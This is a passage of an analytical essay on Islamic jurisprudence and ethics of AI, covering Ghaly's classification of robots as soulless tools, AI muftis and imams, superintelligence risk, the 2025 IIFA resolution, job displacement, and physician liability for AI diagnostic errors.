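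Ghaly discusses slaves and animals because historical jurists treated both as property with rights, and some secular writers have wondered whether robots might belong in a similar category. He makes clear that he isn't defending the old rules on slavery. He argues that robots don't belong in this category, because slaves and animals had rights on account of their souls. He knows of no authoritative Muslim scholar who held that anything other than humans and animals has a soul. A plough might be the most expensive part of a farming contract, but that never gave it a higher moral standing than the ox. Al-Jazari called his figures "boy" or "elephant" after their shapes, but he used the ordinary words for tools and models when he referred to them as objects.

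For Ghaly, humans cannot give AI a soul, because ensoulment is an act of God. An AI system is therefore a tool with commercial value, which people may buy, lease, lend or give away. It has no dignity that others must respect, and it cannot be liable for the damage it causes.

According to a Prophetic tradition, God has prescribed moral excellence (*ihsan*) in all things, so a virtuous person will behave well even towards a robot, because of their own character rather than anything the robot is owed. Ghaly adds that people can become attached to objects. The philosophers al-Tawhidi and Miskawayh wrote about affection for a tree or a particular place in a mosque. Shafi'i jurists recommended offering condolences to anyone who had suffered a serious loss, even of something without a soul. By that reasoning, it would be proper to console someone whose companion robot had broken down.

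### What if a machine could suffer?

Ghaly explicitly sets aside whether future AI systems could be sentient or self-aware, and says only that nobody can claim they have souls. This is probably the largest gap in his argument. Many secular philosophers think that anything able to suffer has moral claims on others, whatever it is made of. The jurists' rulings on animals lend this view some support. They required owners to feed their animals and worried that animals cannot complain, so they seem to have had hunger and pain in mind. Ghaly's own method involves finding the reason for a ruling. If the reason for these duties is that animals suffer, the duties would extend to a machine that suffered, with or without a soul.

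A defender of Ghaly could reply that the case is impossible. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century theologian whom Ghaly quotes at length, described the soul as a subtle, luminous body that runs through the organs like water through a rose. On his account, the organs feel and move voluntarily only while they respond to the soul, so a machine without a soul would feel nothing, even if its cries were convincing.

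But this reply makes it harder to be sure that a machine has no soul. If feeling comes only from the soul, strong evidence that a machine felt pain would also be evidence that God had given it a soul. Human manufacture would not rule that out, since Muslims believe that God ensouls children conceived in a laboratory. Alan Turing similarly suggested in 1950 that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. Reiss, in *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, asks what would have to be true for robots never to become persons. Ghaly would have to answer that God will not give them souls, which is a claim about what God will do rather than what engineers can build.

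AbuTaleb and colleagues also conclude that AI systems are only tools, but their reason is that these systems lack sentience, will and moral agency. Evidence could in principle show that they were wrong about sentience, so their position is more open to refutation than Ghaly's. It also makes clearer what would have to change before Muslims should reconsider.

Ghaly accepts that the old classification is too crude. He doesn't expect anyone to argue seriously that robots have souls, but he thinks the benefits of AI will challenge a scheme that puts a conversational robot in the same class as a plough. He calls for finer categories among things without souls. This has some precedent. A few scholars gave plants their own class because plants are alive but have no soul. Ghaly doesn't think that scheme has significant consequences for AI, and he does not yet say what the new categories should be.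 He does suggest that duties concerning robots would come from a person's relationship with God, the rights of the robot's human owner, and the person's own virtue.

### Robot imams and AI muftis

A being without the rights that come with a soul can still be useful, but some jobs require more than usefulness. Ghaly holds that a robot would be unfit to serve as an imam leading the daily prayers, even though it might know the Quran better than many human imams and recite it more beautifully. Prayer is part of religious accountability (*taklif*), which requires being both alive and human. Many scholars extend accountability to angels and jinn, the invisible spirits of Islamic belief, but Ghaly knows of nobody who compares robots to either.

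Others reach the same conclusion by considering the worshipper's inner state. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, argues that leading prayer requires intention, consciousness of God and humble reverence. Sheikh Ahmad Kutty, a scholar in Toronto, similarly ruled out sending a robot on pilgrimage in one's place because a robot has no mind or heart. These arguments depend on robots lacking these inner states, whereas Ghaly's would exclude even a robot that had sincere intentions, because it would not be human.

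The case against AI muftis is less simple, because giving a fatwa is not an act of worship in the same sense and the questioner is free to ignore it. CSIS's *Cyber-Sheikh* describes how Dubai's Virtual Ifta service began with simple questions, such as whether a worshipper may fight off someone trying to ruin a prayer. AbuTaleb and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They distinguish transmitting a settled ruling, which even a child can do by reading from a book, from applying the law to someone's personal circumstances. They would let AI transmit settled rulings and help scholars with research, but prohibit it from issuing fatwas independently.

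Mutaz Alkhatib, Ghaly's colleague at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, takes a similar view. In a September 2024 talk that CILE summarised, he said AI could make fatwas quicker and easier to obtain but should not replace a trained mufti's judgment. He worried about biased data, opaque reasoning and the loss of the personal relationship between mufti and questioner, and wanted human oversight.

The strongest argument on the other side is that, as AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge, many Muslims in places with few scholars would have no guidance at all without an AI's answer. They still put accuracy first, because they think a late fatwa is usually an inconvenience while a wrong one damages religion. This seems to underestimate the harm of delay for someone who has to decide tonight whether to fast or whether a divorce is valid. Shoaib Malik, whose work Abdelnour reviews, is more hopeful and thinks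 an "iMufti" could add to the diversity of Islamic jurisprudence if scholars managed it critically.

### Neural networks and the human intellect

Accountability also depends on the intellect (*aql*), and in this respect AI seems closer to humans than a statue or an automaton was. According to CILE, Ghaly asked in his September 2024 lecture what it means for human uniqueness that engineers modelled artificial neural networks on human neurons. If reasoning is what makes humans answerable to God, a machine that reasons might seem answerable too.

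Two months later, Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Healthcare Ethics*, answered by drawing on the fourteenth-century scholar al-Zarkashi, who held that the mental capacity that accountability requires is given by God, not acquired as a skill. Scholars already did not hold animals accountable, even when they behaved fairly rationally. So an AI system can reproduce human mental functions without gaining that capacity, and humans remain answerable for what it does in a clinic.

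Jurists need not revise this answer each time a new model outperforms people at something. But no performance, however good, could count against it, so it will persuade only those who already share the theology. It also gives "intellect" a smaller role in explaining accountability. If a machine can do everything the intellect does and still lack it, then accountability depends on God's choice of humans and hardly at all on their reasoning.

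Yusuf Çelik more or less accepts this in *Answering Divine Love*. He expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to surpass humans in both intelligence and power. He therefore draws on the mystic Ibn al-Arabi to argue that humans are distinct in their capacity to respond to God's love.

### Is the threat from superintelligence "theologically untenable"?

The 2024 report takes a very different view of superintelligence. It says that Muslim scholars deem concerns about its threat to human existence "theologically untenable". The report makes this claim in one sentence and gives no theological argument for it.

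The four sources they cite offer little support. Two are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*. Neither is a work of Islamic theology, and Bostrom argues that the danger is real. The third, *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020), which Ghaly co-wrote, sets out both sides of the debate over the singularity, the hypothesis that machines will outstrip human intelligence and upend human life. The sceptics it describes say that the idea belongs in science fiction or that its supporters lack experience in AI, neither of which is a theological objection.

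The fourth source is a 2019 Islamweb fatwa on whether anyone can make a robot that thinks and has awareness. The other three may be cited only to document the secular debate. If so, the evidence for what "Muslim scholars" believe is this one fatwa, from the website whose muftis Ghaly had criticised for leaving out other opinions.

Some Muslim writers lean toward a similar view. In *An Exploration into the Nature of the Making of Human and Artificial*, Dhaouadi argued partly from the Quran that a considerable gap between human and artificial intelligence would always remain. That prediction has held up poorly in many fields. AbuTaleb and colleagues note that the largest models now solve Olympiad-level problems and detect cancer more accurately than experts. Abdelnour thinks fears of a "god-like" AI come from misunderstanding both technology and theology, but he is discussing whether people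 might come to revere AI, not whether it might kill them.

Others take the prospect more seriously. Noordin and Zailan (2025), writing in a Malaysian journal of information systems, say that the existential and ethical concerns of Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk resonate with Islamic teachings on accountability. Çelik considers a machine more powerful than humanity a real possibility, though he does not predict human extinction. He thinks that if such a machine existed, stewardship of the earth would no longer set humans apart. Yaqub Chaudhary, whom Abdelnour presents as the main critic of AI in Islamic studies, instead fears that people will come to rely on algorithms where they used to rely on God. Engels, in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, finds no unified Islamic doctrine on AI, so the six-author paper should have referred to "some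 Muslim scholars".

The missing argument might be that a machine without a God-given intellect cannot become superintelligent in the full sense. But the danger Bostrom describes depends on what a system can do, whether or not it has a soul or accountability. The argument might instead be that God alone decides when humanity ends. Many Muslims believe this, but it applies equally to nuclear war and plague, and under the same report, doctors may treat patients without consent when a pandemic threatens public health. The theologians Ghaly cites on work held that God's guarantee of provision did not excuse idleness. By the same reasoning, trusting God with humanity's survival would not excuse neglecting a risk to it.

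## How should AI be used at work and in medicine, and who answers for its errors?

In 2023, Ghaly criticised the robot fatwas and proposed that religious scholars work with engineers and computer scientists, as they had with physicians, so that rulings on AI would start from a correct perception of the technology.

### Have scholars and computer scientists worked together?

The 2024 report on AI in healthcare, published by the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH) in Qatar, is partly a response to that call. Ghaly wrote it with Maha El Akoum of WISH. The other four people named on the cover gave "significant insights and comments" on the draft: Sanjay Chawla, a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute; Marwa Qaraqe and Barry Solaiman, an engineer and a lawyer at Ghaly's university; and Mitchell Stotland, a surgeon at the Doha hospital Sidra Medicine. This is a good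 mix of disciplines, but Ghaly was the only specialist in Islamic ethics. That spared the group the quarrels over drafting that divided the 1985 seminar, but it also left no other jurist to challenge his reading of the tradition.

A larger meeting followed in May 2025, when the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA) gathered in Doha. According to its newsletter, *Academy News* (2025), more than 230 scholars and experts from over sixty countries attended, and one of the eight plenary sessions was about AI. Speakers raised algorithmic errors, privacy, bias and the manipulation of information. The newsletter does not name the AI experts or their fields, so it is unclear whether computer scientists had a role comparable to that of doctors at the seminars in Kuwait.

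The outcome was the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult religions or their symbols.
- It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
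- Its use must be honest, documented and transparent.

Most of these would suit a secular code, and writing them would not require much knowledge of how AI works. The resolution does not mention jobs or medical liability. It recommends specialised symposia and a study of whether AI can have legal personality.

The Academy had also reviewed ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), which 53 ICESCO member countries approved in March 2025. ICESCO is an Islamic counterpart to UNESCO, and SDAIA is the Saudi authority whose 2022 principles contained little about religion.

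In *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 33 papers on AI submitted to the session. They found that most scholars denied AI legal capacity and kept responsibility with humans. The papers focused mainly on legal questions and addressed ethics only implicitly, through the higher objectives of sharia. Fazal, in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, takes up Ghaly's idea of the "co-mufti" and makes a similar complaint. He thinks jurists debating AI often treat a fatwa as a codified ruling and neglect its older role as ethical reasoning about a particular situation.

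The papers went against Ghaly on humanoid robots. According to IslamOnline's *مؤتمر مجمع الفقه الإسلامي بالدوحة.. الذكاء الاصطناعي وحماية الطفولة على طاولة العلماء*, an Arabic report on the session, only one researcher would permit machines with a complete human or animal form. The others who took a position prohibited them unless the figure lacked a vital part, and some also made an exception for need. This is essentially the Islamweb position that Ghaly had criticised two years earlier. The researchers may have known his argument and worried more than he does about imitating God's creation. Either way, they had not adopted his view based on his preferred precedent, the medieval automata. The Academy left the question out of its resolution.

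The researchers also disagreed about whether AI can have legal capacity, which probably explains why the Academy asked for a further study. Most classed AI with animals, which have no legal capacity. Some of those who would grant it capacity borrowed from the old rules on slaves. Ghaly had rejected both comparisons. One researcher thought a "robot mufti" might eventually join the fiqh academies as an active member, which takes the idea of a co-mufti much further than Ghaly did.

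Academic conferences do not issue rulings, but they have been more clearly interdisciplinary. The organisers of Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *AI Ethics* conference in September 2025 wanted technologists and policymakers to attend alongside scholars.

### AI and the value of work

Ghaly largely accepts AI that helps people do their jobs. If a system takes over a doctor's repetitive tasks, the doctor has more time for complex cases and for talking to patients. Moral excellence (*ihsan*) covers professional skill as well as character.

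Ghaly rejects any policy that encourages people to be idle while machines work for them, even if the policy makes them richer. In his view, people need work to please God, give their lives meaning and secure salvation, as well as to earn a living. The philosopher and physician Avicenna wanted rulers to abolish unemployment so that everyone in the city had a role.

This argument opposes idleness but does not clearly require everyone to have a paid job. Several of the philosophers Ghaly cites held that people could practise a craft in return for gratitude instead of money. Someone who lived on income from machines and spent the day teaching children or nursing a parent would seem to satisfy them. Ghaly does not discuss such a person, though a society could run out of jobs long before it ran out of useful things to do. He does ask whether AI will give new appeal to the minority Sufi view that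 devotion ranks above labour.

He is more worried about AI that replaces workers. He expects workers such as receptionists, shop assistants, proofreaders and couriers to lose their jobs first, and they are unlikely to get the new jobs in data mining or robotics. The national economy may even improve while they are worse off. Ghaly appeals to a principle of Islamic ethics that people with more power have more responsibility and people with less power are owed more protection. Displaced workers should therefore have their financial needs met for as long as they are out of work, and their need for meaningful work is permanent. He doesn't say whether employers, AI companies or the state should provide this. The line between assisting and replacing is also less clear than he suggests, since a tool that helps one proofreader do the work of five also replaces the other four.

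Ghaly's historical precedent for fears about jobs is the scribes of Istanbul, who copied books by hand and numbered between 20,000 and 90,000 in the eighteenth century. To protest against printing, they put manuscripts and writing tools in a coffin and marched with it to the graveyard. Muslims later embraced printing, and Ghaly concludes that such fears depend on circumstances and do not make a technology evil in itself.

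That is reasonable, but Ghaly describes what happened to printing without reporting what happened to the scribes. By his own principle, the later benefits to readers would not excuse leaving the scribes without support. The fatwas against printing religious books also protected a large part of the scribes' market, whether or not the muftis intended this. Workers whom AI displaces have no such protection if jurists permit the technology from the start.

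In 2023, Ghaly took no position on whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created. AI agents have since become much more capable. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, measuring how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. The index does not measure job losses, but it suggests that skilled freelancers are at risk, as well as couriers and receptionists. Retraining people for technical work looks like a weaker answer than it did in 2023.

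### God, the patient and the physician

In the WISH report, Ghaly and colleagues base their account of medical accountability on three parties: God, who created and owns the human body; the patient, who holds it in trust; and the physician, who intervenes in it. The physician needs God's permission, the patient's consent and professional competence to intervene, and answers to God in the hereafter and to legal or professional authorities in this life. An AI system cannot be accountable, so it does not become a fourth party. Ghaly also wrote a companion chapter for specialists in religion and law, *Islamic Ethico-legal Perspectives on Medical Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

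God's permission is the easiest condition to meet. Prophetic traditions endorse medicine, and using AI does not change that. Euthanasia and human cloning remain forbidden whatever tools a doctor uses. The physician must also intend to provide care or some other permitted benefit, which rules out ordering unnecessary x-rays for profit. Ghaly and his co-authors expect a similar abuse with AI, in which doctors exaggerate what the technology can do to justify exorbitant fees.

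Patient consent has two foundations. Because patients are God's trustees, most scholars require doctors to get the patient's permission, except in emergencies or when public health is at risk. A minority would let a competent doctor treat a disease without permission, because healing is a noble deed. The doctor-patient relationship is also a contract, and in Islamic law too much uncertainty (*gharar*) about what one party is providing can invalidate a contract.

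Ghaly and colleagues infer that doctors should tell patients when they use AI, because it is still new and patients may not expect it. This reason will weaken as AI becomes routine. They go further in their recommendation to policymakers, calling for regulations that require doctors to disclose their use of AI and how far they relied on it. That duty is easier to defend if patients have an interest in knowing how their doctor reached a judgement even when AI is common.

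They also suggest that patients could donate their medical data for training AI as charity (*sadaqa*), which Muslims give in the hope of God's reward. Donors could set conditions to prevent uses that violate God's authority over the body. According to the report, a system developed on European data may work less well in the Middle East, and these donations could help with that problem.

But a donor can hardly enforce a condition once a company has trained a model on the data. Genetic data also reveals things about relatives who did not consent. Ghaly had doubted that parents could consent to gene editing on behalf of a long line of descendants, and a similar doubt applies to donors and their relatives. The report calls for ethical oversight of data donation without saying how that oversight would deal with either problem.

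### Who is liable for a missed tumour?

Suppose an AI system marks a patient's scan as clear, the physician accepts the result, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. For Ghaly and colleagues, liability would depend on the facts.

| Facts | Who is liable | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator had licensed the device and the patient knew about it | Possibly the licensing authority, instead of the physician | Whether a licence should excuse the physician |
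| The device had no licence and the patient did not know about it | The physician | Little |
| The patient consented, knowing that the physician lacked expertise | Jurists disagree | Most hold an incompetent physician liable anyway; some excuse one who deceived nobody |
| The device had a licence but the patient did not know about it | The report gives no answer | Whether silence alone makes the physician liable for the injury |
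| The device had a design defect | Possibly the designers | The traditional view holds physicians responsible for faulty tools |
| The training data was biased | Possibly the data scientists, if the bias was unjustified | What would justify a bias |

The answer for licensed devices is the least convincing. The report links it to corporate liability, which the IIFA has endorsed. But the report's example of shared liability is a medical team, in which each member answers for their own mistakes and the leader shares liability for errors of supervision. A regulator that approved a device years earlier was not supervising anyone in the clinic. Ghaly and his co-authors also warn against "automation bias", in which clinicians trust a machine over their own judgement. A physician who ignored an obvious tumour because the software had missed it should presumably be liable even if the software was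 licensed.

If the device was licensed but the patient knew nothing about it, the physician arguably breached the patient's right to information. The report generally holds physicians liable for breaching patients' rights. Whether the physician should also pay for the harm from the tumour seems to depend on what the patient would have done if told, for example whether they would have asked a second doctor to read the scan.

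Jurists' disagreement about incompetent physicians matters here because few doctors have long experience with new AI tools. The report does not settle whether this inexperience makes them "ignorant" in the legal sense. It suggests a middle position, which would excuse a physician who consulted a team and whose decision met the standard of a respectable minority of the profession.

The report also draws on an older dispute about patients who consent to something God forbids, such as a procedure that ends their life or removes an organ unnecessarily. Most jurists do not hold the physician liable in this world, though the act is still a sin. A minority hold the physician liable, and others excuse the loss of an organ but not a death. Ghaly and his co-authors take this to show that a patient's permission could also relieve a physician of liability when using AI leads to death or the loss of an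 organ's function. This looks like the wrong precedent, because the patient with the missed tumour agreed to a diagnosis, not to the injury.

IslamOnline reports that most researchers with papers at the IIFA session would hold the manufacturer liable when a fault in a self-driving vehicle's software causes damage, and the owner liable for neglecting maintenance. Nearly all of them would apply the existing rules on physicians' liability to medical AI. A doctor might therefore be liable for the kind of software fault that would be the manufacturer's responsibility in a car.

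Ashaari and colleagues propose a more general approach, dividing responsibility among developers, owners, operators and users according to each one's control, role and benefit. Islamic law also distinguishes between causing harm directly and indirectly. In the tumour case, the physician is closest to the harm, but the developer may have had more control over the error.

Biased data raises the same difficulty. If the developer trained the system only on European scans and sold it as suitable for everyone, the developer seems mainly at fault. If the developer warned the hospital about this limit, and the hospital used the system on Gulf patients without testing it, more of the blame should fall on the hospital.

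### Can a patient agree to a service nobody can explain?

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning even experts cannot fully trace how they reach a result. Ghaly and colleagues argue that a physician who cannot understand such a system is not ignorant in the legal sense, because no human has the missing knowledge. The physician must still assess how well the system works and explain its benefits, risks and limitations. Ghaly and colleagues also hold that a medical contract requires a clear service, but do not explain how an opaque system meets that requirement.

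The two positions are compatible if the service is the diagnosis, not the reasoning behind it. Patients have long accepted drugs whose mechanism their doctors could not fully explain, provided the doctors knew how often the drugs worked and what harm they did. A physician who can tell a patient how often an AI system misses tumours in similar patients has described the service fairly clearly. If nobody has tested the system on such patients, the uncertainty is about the service itself, and the contract looks much more doubtful. The requirement of clarity therefore gives hospitals a religious reason to test AI systems on their own patients.

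The excuse also covers only knowledge that no human has. If a company keeps its training data or known failures secret, a physician could ask for that information, and one who uses the system without asking has a weaker excuse. The report advises preferring tools that are both accurate and transparent, but it doesn't say which to choose when the more accurate tool is more opaque. If the difference in accuracy is large, a duty to provide competent care would seem to favour the opaque tool.

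Opacity can also leave victims without compensation, as the report acknowledges, because liability for design defects and biased data depends on finding the cause of the injury. This is a good reason for its proposal that medical teams, institutions and developers should share liability under a new legal framework. Classical Islamic law has a possible model, which the report does not use. When someone killed another person by accident, a group, usually the killer's male relatives, paid the compensation, so the victim's family did not depend on one person's means. A compulsory fund paid for by hospitals and developers could work similarly, though somebody would still have to decide how much each should contribute.

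The report's other recommendations include transparency standards, more research on Islamic ethics and AI, and ethical training for developers. It also recommends lectures and university courses to teach computer scientists about Islamic ethics. It does not recommend that religious scholars study machine learning or meet regularly with the people who build these systems.
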